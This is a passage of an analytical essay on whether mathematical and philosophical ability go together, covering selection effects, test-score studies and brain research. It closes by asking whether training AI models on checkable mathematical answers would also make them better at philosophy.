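*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives a general reason to expect the opposite. The tennis players with the fastest serves are good but not the very best, and the tallest basketball players are not the best either. To explain this, Lewis supposes that wealth depends equally on intelligence and hard work, and that the two are unrelated. For every ten people 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are several hundred at 3. Probably none of the ten is also exceptionally hard-working, but a few of the several hundred will be, and they will end up richer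 than any of the ten.

(Lewis also illustrates the point with someone 4 standard deviations above average on one measure who should expect to be only 2 above on another. He says this holds when *R*-squared is 0.5, but the calculation needs *r* itself to be 0.5.)

The same thing happens with mathematics and philosophy. If *r* = 0.6, someone *t* standard deviations above average in mathematics must exceed their predicted philosophical ability by (*t* − 0.6*t*) / 0.8, or 0.5*t*, residual standard deviations to be equally good at philosophy. The chance of this falls steadily as *t* rises.

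| Level in mathematics | Chance of the same level or higher in philosophy | Chance for anyone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 7 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.13% | 50 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 700 |

The second column shows that the two talents overlap less at higher levels, where a smaller share of people have both. The last column shows that double talent nevertheless becomes more overrepresented relative to chance, which may explain why people think the talents go together. Anyone who notices how improbable Leibniz was is looking at this ratio.

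This impression can also arise because we usually ask only whether a mathematician's philosophy is worth reading, not whether it is as good as her mathematics. Suppose that writing philosophy worth reading takes philosophical talent 2 standard deviations above average. At *r* = 0.6, someone with average mathematical talent has a 0.6% chance of reaching that level, someone 2 standard deviations above average has a 16% chance, and someone 4 above has a 69% chance. We would then see respectable philosophy from most great mathematicians and few mediocre ones, even without any special link at the top. The extra attention that famous authors get would exaggerate the pattern.

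So the impression is compatible with a moderate correlation. That doesn't prove the model right, and it could well be wrong at the extremes, where nobody has good data. If a rare trait made a few people extraordinary at every kind of abstract thought, the best mathematicians and the best philosophers would be the same people more often than the table implies. Detecting this would require showing that the chance of a match stops falling, or rises, at the highest levels.

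Another worry is that achievement does not follow a bell curve. Downey's *Greatest GOAT of All Time?* suggests that in many fields it follows a lognormal distribution, in which the best can be enormously better than the next best. This alone would not change the percentages, because if achievement in each field rises with talent, stretching the scale leaves everyone's rank the same. But it does widen the gaps, so a great mathematician whose philosophical talent is only at its expected 2.4 would fall much further short of the great philosophers' achievements.

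### How choosing famous people hides a correlation

The calculations above are about everyone, but historians study people who became famous. Selecting people for fame can change a correlation, even from positive to negative.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Downey, in *Berkson Goes to College*, illustrates it with the scores of about 1,400 young Americans on the SAT, a college admission test. Their math and verbal scores had a correlation of 0.73. He then applied hypothetical admission rules to these scores. Among students with a combined score of at least 1320, the correlation was −0.33. Among those with 720 or higher on at least one part, it was −0.38. For a college that takes students with at least 1220 but loses those with 1320 or more to better colleges, it was about −0.8.

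The "either part" rule is the closest to how people become famous, because they become famous for being outstanding at something and can be ordinary at everything else. The students admitted under this rule are good at mathematics, good with language, or both, and few are good at both. Anyone admitted without high marks in mathematics must have had high marks in language. So among the admitted students, poor mathematics predicts good language.

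If the famous people in the imaginary billion are those at least 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics or in philosophy, there are about 62,000 of them at *r* = 0.6. Of the great mathematicians among them, 3.6% are also great philosophers. The other famous people are all great philosophers, since they would not be famous otherwise. A historian who studied only the famous would therefore conclude that mathematical talent is a severe handicap in philosophy. In the whole population, however, being a great mathematician raises the chance of being a great philosopher from about 0.003% to 3.6%.

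Less extreme selection can also produce a negative correlation. McElreath (2017) simulated 500 scientific papers whose rigour and originality had a correlation of 0.25. Among the tenth with the highest sum of the two, the correlation was negative.

This probably explains part of the contrast between Frege and Penrose. Frege left no major theorem in geometry or analysis, so hardly anyone would remember him if his logic had failed. Penrose would be famous for his work on collapsing stars even if he had never written about the mind. We should therefore expect the weaker mathematician to look like the better philosopher. The same goes for Russell and Whitehead, though less clearly, because Whitehead's fame outside philosophy rests largely on a book he wrote with Russell. Selection would have to be ruled out before these pairs could show that too much mathematics makes someone a worse philosopher.

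The scientific literature on exceptional people has the same problem. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, composers, athletes and chess players. It found that early and later top performers are mostly different people. For example, the world's ten best chess players under fourteen and the ten best adults are nearly 90% different people. At the highest adult levels, those who performed better early on tended to reach a lower peak. One of the explanations it suggested is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find the one that suits them best.

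The statistical geneticist Michel Nivard objected to the second finding. As quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), he says that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative slope among the elite is "the mechanical consequence of selection". A later preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse such relations, and that the result depends on how narrowly one defines the elite. This doesn't prove that Güllich and colleagues' explanations are wrong. Selection and a real change at the top could both be at work, and the negative slope is not enough to tell them apart.

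The finding that the early and later elites are 90% different people is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two elites can barely overlap even when the underlying abilities are strongly related. At *r* = 0.6, more than 96% of the great mathematicians in the imaginary billion are not great philosophers.

### Why the names do not count separately

A list chosen for double talent has the opposite bias from a list of famous people. If we look only for mathematicians who wrote notable philosophy, every name will seem to confirm the link. We can't measure a correlation from such a list, because it leaves out the mathematicians who wrote none and so gives us nobody to compare with those on it.

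The names are also less independent than they look. According to Zócalo Public Square's *Mapping Big Thinkers and Their Ideas*, the sociologist Randall Collins spent 25 years mapping the networks of 3,000 philosophers and mathematicians. He was interested in who influenced whom rather than in how many people belonged to both groups. In The New York Review of Books' summary, he concluded that philosophers almost always belong to a small number of competing groups, and that self-sufficient philosophers are the exception.

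Most of the mathematicians who changed modern philosophy fit his description. Whitehead taught Russell, Russell taught Wittgenstein, and Ramsey helped translate Wittgenstein's first book and simplified Russell and Whitehead's theory of types. Gödel proved his theorem for a system based on theirs, and Turing built on Gödel's work. If Russell had become an economist, as he once considered, several of these people might have done something else. Because their careers were so connected, these six people are not independent evidence of a link between the two talents.

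Birth date matters as well. Frege, Husserl, Whitehead, Russell and Brouwer were all born between 1848 and 1881, and reached maturity while the foundations of mathematics were in dispute. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Not-So-Silent Generation in Philosophy*, finds that people born between 1928 and 1945 are overrepresented among the authors whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites most. Kripke and David Lewis belong to that generation. Lewis located great philosophers born between 500 BC and 1900 in the birth order of everyone born in that period. If every birth had carried the same chance of greatness, they would have been spread evenly, but their distribution was very uneven. Either talent varies a great deal from one period to another or, more plausibly, opportunity and recognition do.

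Some people may also be known in both fields because philosophy helped their mathematics. In *Luke Muehlhauser interviews me about philosophical progress*, the computer scientist Aaronson says that Gödel and Turing, among others, read a lot of philosophy and used it as "a sort of springboard into science". He mentions Rebecca Goldstein's argument that Gödel's incompleteness theorem was partly a reaction against people in Vienna who equated truth with provability. If she is right, philosophy gave Gödel a reason to look for the theorem, which it could have done even if he had no unusual talent for philosophy.

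A better study would start with mathematicians chosen only for their mathematics, such as every winner of the Fields Medal, and ask philosophers to judge their philosophical writing without knowing who wrote it. It would need a second group, equally distinguished in another demanding subject, to separate mathematical talent from general intelligence. Even then, most of the medallists would have written no philosophy, and it would be hard to tell whether they lacked the talent or the interest.

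## Test scores, training and brain studies of mathematical and philosophical ability

Test scores avoid the main weakness of a list of famous names because they include people who never became famous. The largest relevant study, *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025), analysed the records of 649,511 students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, at 804 American colleges and universities.

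The students filled in one survey at the start of their first year and another at the end of their last. They reported their SAT scores in the first survey. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any scores they had on the GRE, a graduate school admission test, or the LSAT, a law school admission test that mostly covers logic. Students who graduated from 2010 onwards instead answered two sets of questions about themselves in both surveys. The "Habits of Mind" questions covered traits such as curiosity and intellectual rigour, and the "Pluralistic Orientation" questions mainly covered open-mindedness.

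### Who chooses philosophy

Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal SAT had 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy. About 7.5 students in 1,000 majored in philosophy, so an increase of this size would raise the figure to nearly 12. The odds were 34% higher for students who scored one standard deviation higher on Habits of Mind, and 13% higher for the same difference on Pluralistic Orientation. Math SAT scores were not a significant predictor.

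Because the model includes both SAT scores, the math result means that among students with the same verbal score, those who were better at mathematics were no more likely to choose philosophy. Philosophy majors could still be better than average at mathematics. Suppose that both scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.7 (Downey's sample had 0.73), and that only the verbal score affects the choice. If the odds of choosing philosophy rise by 57% per standard deviation of verbal score, philosophy majors would average about 0.45 standard deviations above other students in verbal ability and about 0.3 (0.7 × 0.45) above them in mathematics.

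If philosophy and mathematics required the same skill, we might expect the math score to predict who chooses philosophy even among students with equal verbal scores. The data therefore count somewhat against a single skill. But choice of major is an imperfect measure of ability, because students who excel at mathematics can also choose engineering, physics or economics, and these may attract people who would have made good philosophers.

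### What four years of philosophy seem to add

To estimate the effect of studying philosophy, Prinzing and Vazquez compared final-year scores after adjusting for first-year scores. They adjusted GRE and LSAT scores for SAT scores, and the two sets of self-ratings for students' earlier answers to the same questions.

| Final-year measure, adjusted | Philosophy majors | Other majors | Rank of philosophy |
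|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (maximum 800) | 573 | 540 | 1st of 57 majors |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| LSAT (maximum 180) | 157 | 155 | 1st of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | Higher by 0.24 standard deviations | | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | Higher by 0.21 standard deviations | | 6th of 62 |

Philosophy majors therefore improved more than other students in verbal and logical reasoning but not in mathematics. A second method, which gives more weight to students whose backgrounds made their choice of major unlikely, produced almost the same estimates: a gain of about 30 points on GRE Verbal and 2 on the LSAT, and no significant change on GRE Quantitative.

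The effects are probably smaller than Prinzing and Vazquez report. They give the 33-point difference on GRE Verbal as 0.48 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 69 points. The standard deviation of GRE Verbal scores at the time was well over 100, so Prinzing and Vazquez probably divided by the smaller spread among students with similar SAT scores. Relative to the spread among all test takers, the difference is closer to 0.3 standard deviations. By the same reasoning, the LSAT difference is about 0.2 rather than the 0.35 they report.

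Students also reported their own SAT, GRE and LSAT scores, and some will have misremembered or exaggerated them. Adjusting for an inaccurate score does not remove all of the original difference. Suppose reported SAT scores had a reliability of 0.8 and future philosophy majors really were 0.45 standard deviations better verbally. Among students who reported the same score, the philosophy majors would still be (1 − 0.8) × 0.45 = 0.09 standard deviations better, which would account for about 10 of the 33 points on GRE Verbal.

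The LSAT result has another weakness, which Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy may have attracted students who were already good at logic in ways their SAT scores didn't reflect. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and students who have long planned on law school may prepare for it more. Prinzing and Vazquez also checked whether only the best philosophy majors took these tests. They found that students with high SAT scores were more likely to take them, but no more so in philosophy than in other majors.

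### GRE scores of future philosophers and mathematicians

The GRE scores in that study are more than twenty years old, and the test's scale has since changed. ETS, which runs the GRE, publishes newer averages grouped by the field people say they intend to study in graduate school. The averages below are for people who took the test between July 2021 and June 2024, including 937 who intended to study philosophy and about 14,300 who intended to study the mathematical sciences.

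| GRE section | Philosophy | Mathematical sciences | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal Reasoning (130–170) | 160 (+1.1) | 154 (+0.3) | Philosophy higher by 0.7 |
| Quantitative Reasoning (130–170) | 156 (−0.1) | 165 (+0.8) | Mathematics higher by 0.9 |
| Analytical Writing (0–6) | 4.3 (+0.9) | 3.6 (+0.1) | Philosophy higher by 0.8 |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations above or below the average of everyone who took the test. They are based on ETS figures for a slightly earlier period, July 2020 to June 2023. The average verbal score in that period was 151.29, with a standard deviation of 8.27, so a score of 160 is (160 − 151.29) / 8.27, or about 1.1, standard deviations above average. "Mathematical sciences" includes statistics and actuarial science, but this makes little difference. For mathematics alone, ETS reports averages of 155 for verbal, 164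 for quantitative and 3.8 for writing in the earlier period.

Future philosophers had the highest verbal average of any broad field and tied with religion and theology for the highest writing average. Their quantitative average was ordinary only in comparison with other GRE takers, more than 87,000 of whom intended to study computing and averaged 162 in that section. Philosophers do well in mathematics compared with the other humanities. Future historians, for example, averaged 156 in verbal and 150 in quantitative, about half a standard deviation below future philosophers in both.

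That could simply mean philosophy attracts students who are better at tests in general. Classics is a more useful comparison because its applicants do slightly better than philosophers in the verbal section. ETS lists classics under two headings for 2020 to 2023, with verbal averages of 162 and 161 and quantitative averages of 152 and 154. Philosophers averaged 160 in verbal and 156 in quantitative. So when verbal ability is about equal, philosophers seem to be better at mathematics by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. This is some evidence of a link between philosophy and mathematics that classics does not share, but the difference is small, and fewer than 300 classicists took the test.

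Many applicants to American graduate schools in mathematics come from countries where English is not the main language, so they take the verbal and writing sections in a second language. Their scores partly reflect this, so the true difference in verbal reasoning between future mathematicians and philosophers is probably smaller than 0.7. ETS's *A Snapshot of the Individuals Who Took the GRE® General Test* also warns users not to generalize from its data, which come partly from optional questions about test takers' backgrounds.

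Group averages can't show how strongly the two abilities go together in individuals. Philosophers could be average at mathematics as a group even if the best philosophers among them were also the best mathematicians. The groups also differ in size. About 29% of future philosophers scored at least 165 in the verbal section, compared with 10% of future mathematicians, but so many more people apply in mathematics that about five times as many future mathematicians reached that score (about 1,460, compared with about 275 future philosophers).

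The quantitative section is also so easy that it cannot identify exceptional mathematicians. Of the test takers intending to study mathematical sciences, 23% got the maximum score of 170. This group can include both people who will prove major theorems and people who will struggle in graduate school.

### Tilt

The two groups score almost the same overall. Their verbal and quantitative scores, measured in standard deviations, average about 0.5 for philosophy and 0.6 for mathematics. They differ mainly in tilt, which is a person's quantitative score minus their verbal score. The average tilt is about −1.1 standard deviations for philosophy and +0.5 for mathematics.

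The best evidence on tilt comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its researchers gave the SAT to children of twelve and thirteen, years before students normally take it. The test is easy for bright seventeen-year-olds, but hard enough for these younger children to reveal large differences among the bright ones.

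In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 participants from the top 1% of ability, whom the study had followed for more than 25 years. They added each child's mathematics and verbal scores to get a "level", and subtracted the verbal score from the mathematics score to get a "tilt". A child with 600 in mathematics and 450 in verbal has a level of 1050 and a tilt of +150, while a child with the reverse scores has the same level and a tilt of −150. Level helped predict whether the children would accomplish something notable as adults. Tilt helped predict the field of those accomplishments, such as whether they would publish a novel or get a patent, or become professors in the humanities or in science and mathematics.

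Later studies found similar patterns among even more exceptional children. In 2013 Harrison Kell, Lubinski and Benbow described 320 people who had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part before they were thirteen, a level that about one child in 10,000 reaches. By their late thirties, their careers tended to match their early strengths. In 2016 another group reported much the same after following 259 people of similar ability from a talent search at Duke University.

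Like Downey's admission rules, selecting children for a high score on either part of the test makes tilt more common in these samples than among everyone with the same overall level. This selection does not explain why children with a verbal tilt so often went into the humanities.

But tilt may predict what people choose better than it predicts what they could do. A thirteen-year-old who scores 750 in mathematics and 650 in the verbal part reasons better with words than almost anyone of that age, but will probably still prefer mathematics, where the advantage is larger. If Kripke had found logic slightly more rewarding than philosophy, he might have written no philosophy, even with the same talent. So the small number of people who excel in both fields isn't evidence that others lack the ability.

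These studies also compared broad areas and did not examine philosophy separately. A philosopher who works on logic may have a tilt closer to a mathematician's than to a novelist's, and averages for the humanities would hide this. The SAT also leaves out spatial ability, the skill of imagining how objects look when turned or folded. Kell and colleagues found that among 563 gifted children, the two SAT scores accounted for 10.8% of the variation in later patents and kinds of publications, and a test of spatial ability accounted for another 7.6%. Mathematicians who think in pictures may therefore have a strength that the SAT doesn't measure and philosophers seldom need.

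An individual's tilt is also harder to measure than either score. ETS gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the GRE's verbal section and 2.6 for the quantitative section. Subtracting one score from the other combines their errors, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 2.6²), or about 4.1 points. Many people who seem to have a slight tilt may have none, but averages over hundreds of people are much more reliable.

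### Whether mathematics teaches people to reason

If studying mathematics improves reasoning in general, it could make people better philosophers without any shared talent. Psychologists testing this have mostly used conditional statements, because people often get them wrong and both subjects depend on them. Suppose a card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and it is true that if the letter is A, the number is 3.

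| We also learn that | Someone concludes that | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| the letter is A | the number is 3 | Yes |
| the letter is not A | the number is not 3 | No |
| the number is 3 | the letter is A | No |
| the number is not 3 | the letter is not A | Yes |

In 2013 Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis compared students in England who were studying mathematics in their last years of school with others who were studying English literature. They tested both groups on problems like these at the beginning and end of a year. The mathematics students changed more, although their courses did not teach conditional logic. They became better at rejecting the two conclusions that do not follow, but also more likely to reject the last one, which does follow. They seem to have moved towards treating an "if" statement as irrelevant whenever the "if" part is not known to be true.

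That attitude is useful to mathematics students, who usually start a proof by assuming the "if" part. It is less useful in philosophy, where people constantly give up an assumption because it leads to a false conclusion. They are using the last inference, from "the number is not 3" to "the letter is not A". Boghossian and Lindsay expected mathematics to teach this habit. The students learned to distrust bad arguments, but they didn't learn to reason this way, at least about abstract letters and numbers.

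Attridge, Maria Doritou and Inglis later ran a similar study in Cyprus, where everyone studies mathematics until the end of school but some take a more intensive course. The reasoning of students on the intensive course again changed. But students had still chosen their course, so self-selection remained a problem.

The evidence from university students is weaker. In 2009 Inglis and Adrian Simpson reported that new mathematics undergraduates reasoned better about conditionals than arts undergraduates, and that differences in intelligence did not seem to explain this. But the mathematics students did not clearly improve during their studies. Inglis and Simpson suggested that either school mathematics had already had its effect or mathematics attracts people disposed to think more carefully. In 1990 Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett had found that American undergraduates in the natural sciences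 improved at conditional reasoning over four years, but so did humanities students, so the improvement was not specific to mathematics.

Even a course in logic may improve reasoning less than one would expect. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and colleagues tested students before and after a one-term introductory logic course with about forty hours of teaching. The students had to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule like the one above was true. After the course they made only about 3% fewer errors, which could have been due to chance. Critics have since questioned whether this task is a good test of logical reasoning.

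Studying philosophy directly might help more. Prinzing and Vazquez mention only one other study of its effect that used methods designed to rule out self-selection, by Alejandro Farieta and Marcos Delprato in 2024. In that study, Colombian students training to be teachers did better on a test of analysing and evaluating arguments in texts if they had studied philosophy.

Nobody has settled these questions with a large experiment, because it would require randomly assigning students to study mathematics or philosophy for years. The existing studies suggest that training transfers fairly narrowly. A year of mathematics changes how students reason about "if" statements, and four years of philosophy seem to improve verbal and logical test scores but not mathematical ones. These effects could help an ordinary student, but they are far too small to explain the abilities of Frege or Russell.

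### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which looks mathematical. Shane Frederick published the test in 2005, and it consists of short problems that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. One asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people immediately think of 100 minutes.

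In 2010 Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that, among more than 4,000 people, those with training in philosophy scored higher than others with the same level of education. They suggested that philosophers tend to question what seems obvious, but noted that they could not tell from their data whether philosophy makes people reflective or attracts people who already are.

There is some evidence that philosophy attracts people who already reason well. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that some of the differences between philosophers and other people look like selection effects. They had also given a version of the test to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course. These students had hardly studied any philosophy yet, but they scored far above the population average.

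This comparison would be more convincing with a control group of students in the first week of a history course, which would show how much of the difference is specific to philosophy. College students probably do better on such problems than the general population whatever they study, and many people who take an introductory philosophy course don't major in it. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute philosophers' high scores mainly to their training.

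It is also unclear what the test measures. The problems require arithmetic, and people who are good with numbers do better on them. Philosophers' high scores may partly reflect mathematical ability, which would be evidence of a link between the two fields. The scores may also reflect a tendency to check an answer before accepting it. Inglis and Simpson suspected something similar in mathematics students, and Prinzing and Vazquez found that students who rated their intellectual habits highly were more likely to choose philosophy. If mathematicians and philosophers share this tendency, it could draw people to both fields and help them do better in both, even if the fields don't depend on a single talent.

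### Mathematicians of similar intelligence

Another way to look for a special talent is to compare mathematicians with equally intelligent non-mathematicians, since any difference between them is unlikely to come from the general factor alone. Michaela Meier and colleagues compared experts in mathematics with matched groups of non-experts. The experts remembered complicated mathematical material better when it was arranged meaningfully, and they had more original ideas in mathematical tasks, but they were no more creative in general tasks.

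This suggests that much of what makes someone a good mathematician applies only to mathematics. Similarly, chess masters remember positions from real games much better than other people do, but have little advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A mathematician's advantage in finding ideas may depend on knowing a great deal of mathematics, in which case it would not help with a question about free will.

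But the general tasks in such research, like thinking of unusual uses for an ordinary object, are short and not very philosophical. Someone could be poor at this and good at finding a counterexample to a definition of knowledge. The experts had also spent years on mathematics, so the comparison cannot separate talent from practice. To test for a talent shared with philosophy, researchers would have to give both groups philosophical arguments to assess.

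### What brain scans can show

In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of similar standing. The participants listened to short statements and judged whether each was true, false or meaningless. Some were about advanced mathematics, including algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and others about subjects such as history and nature.

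In the mathematicians, statements from all the branches of mathematics tested activated a network in the parietal, frontal and lower temporal parts of the brain. This network lay mostly outside the areas that process language and general knowledge, but overlapped with areas that respond to numbers and simple formulas in non-mathematicians. Amalric and Dehaene concluded that advanced mathematics develops more from a basic sense of number and space than from language.

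This experiment doesn't show whether mathematics and philosophy are separate talents, because none of the statements was philosophical. Philosophers work mostly in words, but deciding whether an argument is valid is different from remembering a fact about history, and the experiment didn't test which brain areas philosophers use to do it.

A 2019 study by Amalric and Dehaene came somewhat closer. It found that words such as "all", "some" and "not" did not activate the mathematical network when they appeared in sentences about other subjects, even though Frege's logic gives an exact account of these words. But understanding a simple sentence with "all" in it is easy, and we can't infer from this result what happens in the brain when someone works out whether a long argument confuses "for every" with "there is".

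Even if philosophy and mathematics used entirely different parts of the brain, ability in the two could still be strongly correlated. People use different muscles to lift with each arm, yet someone with a strong left arm usually has a strong right one. Two tasks may also use the same brain area while practice makes a person good at only one of them. Brain scans show where activity occurs during a task. To find out whether people who are good at one task are also good at another, researchers have to measure how well many people do both, and 15 mathematicians are too few for that.

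### No measure of philosophical achievement

None of these studies measured how good anyone was at philosophy. GRE Verbal tests vocabulary and reading, the LSAT tests logic and reading, and the Cognitive Reflection Test uses problems with known answers. These skills are useful to a philosopher, but a person could do well on all three tests and never have an interesting philosophical idea. Prinzing and Vazquez similarly note that the students' self-ratings in their study do not show whether students use their abilities on the right questions or for the right reasons.

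The writing section of the GRE is probably the closest thing to a test of philosophical ability. ETS says the highest scores go to essays with "insightful, in-depth analysis of complex ideas" and compelling reasons. Two ratings of the same essay agree about 97% of the time, but people's scores are less consistent when they retake the test, and ETS calculates a reliability of only 0.76 from these repeat takers. The quantitative section's reliability is 0.94, so even if the abilities behind the two sections were perfectly correlated, the scores would have a correlation of only √(0.76 × 0.94), or about 0.85.

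Test-takers also have only half an hour to write an essay for this section, on a topic they have not chosen. Frege spent years finding out what was wrong with other accounts of number before he published his own. A test that rewards clear, well-organized answers may favour people who quickly find something reasonable to write over people who would notice that the question is confused.

ETS offers graduate school applicants a separate test in mathematics, with a reliability of 0.92. It has similar tests in physics and psychology but none in philosophy. Philosophers could write one on the history of philosophy or formal logic, where answers can be checked. They would find it much harder to agree on a score for an original argument about free will. Without such scores, nobody can calculate how strongly achievement in philosophy correlates with achievement in mathematics.

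## Whether the human causes of the correlation exist in AI systems

People who are good at mathematics tend to be good with words too, and some of that advantage probably extends to philosophy. A language model may lack whatever causes this pattern in people, since it has no genes and never chose a subject to study. We therefore can't infer from the human correlation that a model that is good at mathematics will be good at philosophy. We have to check whether each human cause has a counterpart in the model.

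| Proposed cause in people | Closest counterpart in a language model | Would it link mathematics and philosophy? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared biology | Size of the network and amount of training | Yes, but it would link most other skills too |
| Schooling | Training text | Only as far as models differ in what they read |
| Motivation | The developer's choice of what to train | Not necessarily |
| A common reasoning skill | Habits of reasoning learned in training | Yes, if the habits carry over |

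Genes, nutrition and health affect the whole brain, so they could make some people better than others at most kinds of thinking. The closest equivalent in an AI model is size. Larger networks with more training predict nearly every kind of text better, from proofs to essays on free will, so we would expect mathematical and philosophical ability to correlate across models of very different sizes.

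A correlation between mathematical and philosophical skill across AI models of different generations would be weak evidence of a shared skill. In a group of children of mixed ages, the taller ones know more words because they tend to be older. Suppose there are two equally large generations of models, and that within each generation the two skills are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. If the newer generation is 3 points better on average at both, each generation's average is 1.5 points from the overall average. This adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of each skill and to their covariance, so the correlation across all the models is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69.

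Schooling links the two subjects in people partly because some children get better teaching in everything. Large models mostly learn from much the same public text, which varies too little to explain why some models are better than others, though it can explain why they all know some of both subjects. Models may also learn philosophy less well than mathematics from this text. Most published proofs are correct, whereas the internet is full of bad philosophical arguments, and a model that learns to predict text learns to imitate those too.

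Someone who enjoys abstract puzzles may practise both mathematics and philosophy for pleasure. But developers choose what a model is trained on, and they have good reasons to choose mathematics and programming, since both are easy to grade and programming is also easy to sell. With a fixed budget, more training in mathematics could leave less for training that would help with philosophy.

A shared reasoning skill is the most interesting candidate because it would link the two fields more closely than general ability does. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists skills that philosophy draws on, including logic and mathematics, the analytic reasoning of lawyers, the calibration and humility of good forecasters, the creativity of scientists and artists, and poets' feeling for language. If he is right, training in mathematics would improve only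 some of the skills a philosopher needs.

### How training on checkable answers works

A model first learns from text. The developer can then train it on checkable answers, roughly as follows:

1. The developer collects problems that have an answer key, or whose solutions a program can test by running code or checking a formal proof.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
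3. A program gives an attempt 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and the others less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are wrong, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

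Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, where training finds the best possible trade-off, the result has a simple form:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A model that used to solve a problem 2% of the time would then solve it about 75% of the time. It would still never solve a problem it had no chance of solving before.

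Nobody can write an answer key for the problem of free will, so the first step excludes most of philosophy. In the formula, the answers to a question that earns no reward keep their old probabilities. But a real network uses many of the same parameters for every subject, so training on equations also changes what it writes about free will. That change could be an improvement if the model learns to check each step, look for counterexamples and abandon an approach that isn't working.

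The training could also make a system worse at philosophy. The reward depends only on the result, so training strengthens whatever habits led to it, including the assumption that every question has one definite answer. That assumption is nearly always true of problems with an answer key, but philosophers often make progress by noticing that a question is confused. Similarly, the English students who took advanced school mathematics rejected a valid inference that philosophers need more often after a year of study.

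### The case that philosophy comes with general ability

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a guest essay that defends a more hopeful view. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, argues from an analogy with evolution:

1. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and nobody had more children by solving philosophical puzzles.
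2. It nevertheless gave people a general ability to reason, which they have used to find philosophical truths.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost everything, may also need a general ability to reason.
4. If so, it may also find philosophical truths without any special training.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that developers can aim for philosophical ability directly, which evolution never did. He gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He is unsure whether this would happen by default.

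The second step depends on how much philosophical truth people have found. Some of his examples are modest, such as the claim that logical positivism, the movement behind the verification principle, was wrong. He also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget any earlier waking. He is sure that on waking she should think the chance of heads is one third. Many good philosophers say one half, so either they or he must have used a general ability to reason and got the wrong answer.

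The third step is weaker for a model trained intensively in mathematics than for a superintelligence. People evolved in groups, where they probably had to judge each other's arguments and motives constantly, usually with no way to check them. Training on checkable answers leaves out this kind of problem. Evolution also produced billions of people with a general ability to reason, but few of them are good at philosophy.

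Bentham's Bulldog himself raises another objection, that careful reasoning might only make beliefs consistent, so someone who starts from the wrong intuitions could reason perfectly and still be wrong. He also considers whether a system that feels no pain could understand why pain is bad. He answers that models learn many human intuitions from human text, and that if understanding requires consciousness, people could build conscious systems.

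The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson gives a different reason to expect philosophy to keep up. He thinks philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Mathematicians also work without experiments, and theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to laboratory physics. Williamson holds that philosophers judge imaginary cases with the same ability anyone uses to work out what would have happened if a bush had not stopped a rolling rock. They then choose between theories much as scientists do, by how simple and informative the theories are and how well they fit the evidence.

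If Williamson is right, philosophy needs no special faculty that an AI system might lack, so it is less likely to be the one subject AI can't master. But his view doesn't imply that a model will pick up philosophy from mathematics, because training in one science may do little for another. A great mathematician may know nothing about kidney medicine, for example, though mathematics and medicine are both sciences. *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom*, which defines philosophy as the study of confusing questions, likewise argues that AI systems at or above the human level would be philosophical, but this claim is about systems that can already do everything else people do.

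### The case that philosophy will lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, worries that the philosophical ability of AI systems will not keep up with their other abilities. Forethought interviewed him about whether the wisdom of the leading systems must lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science. His 2019 essay, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. In mathematics, he argues, a proof can settle any debate, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but a philosophical debate may remain unsettled after any fixed number of objections and replies.

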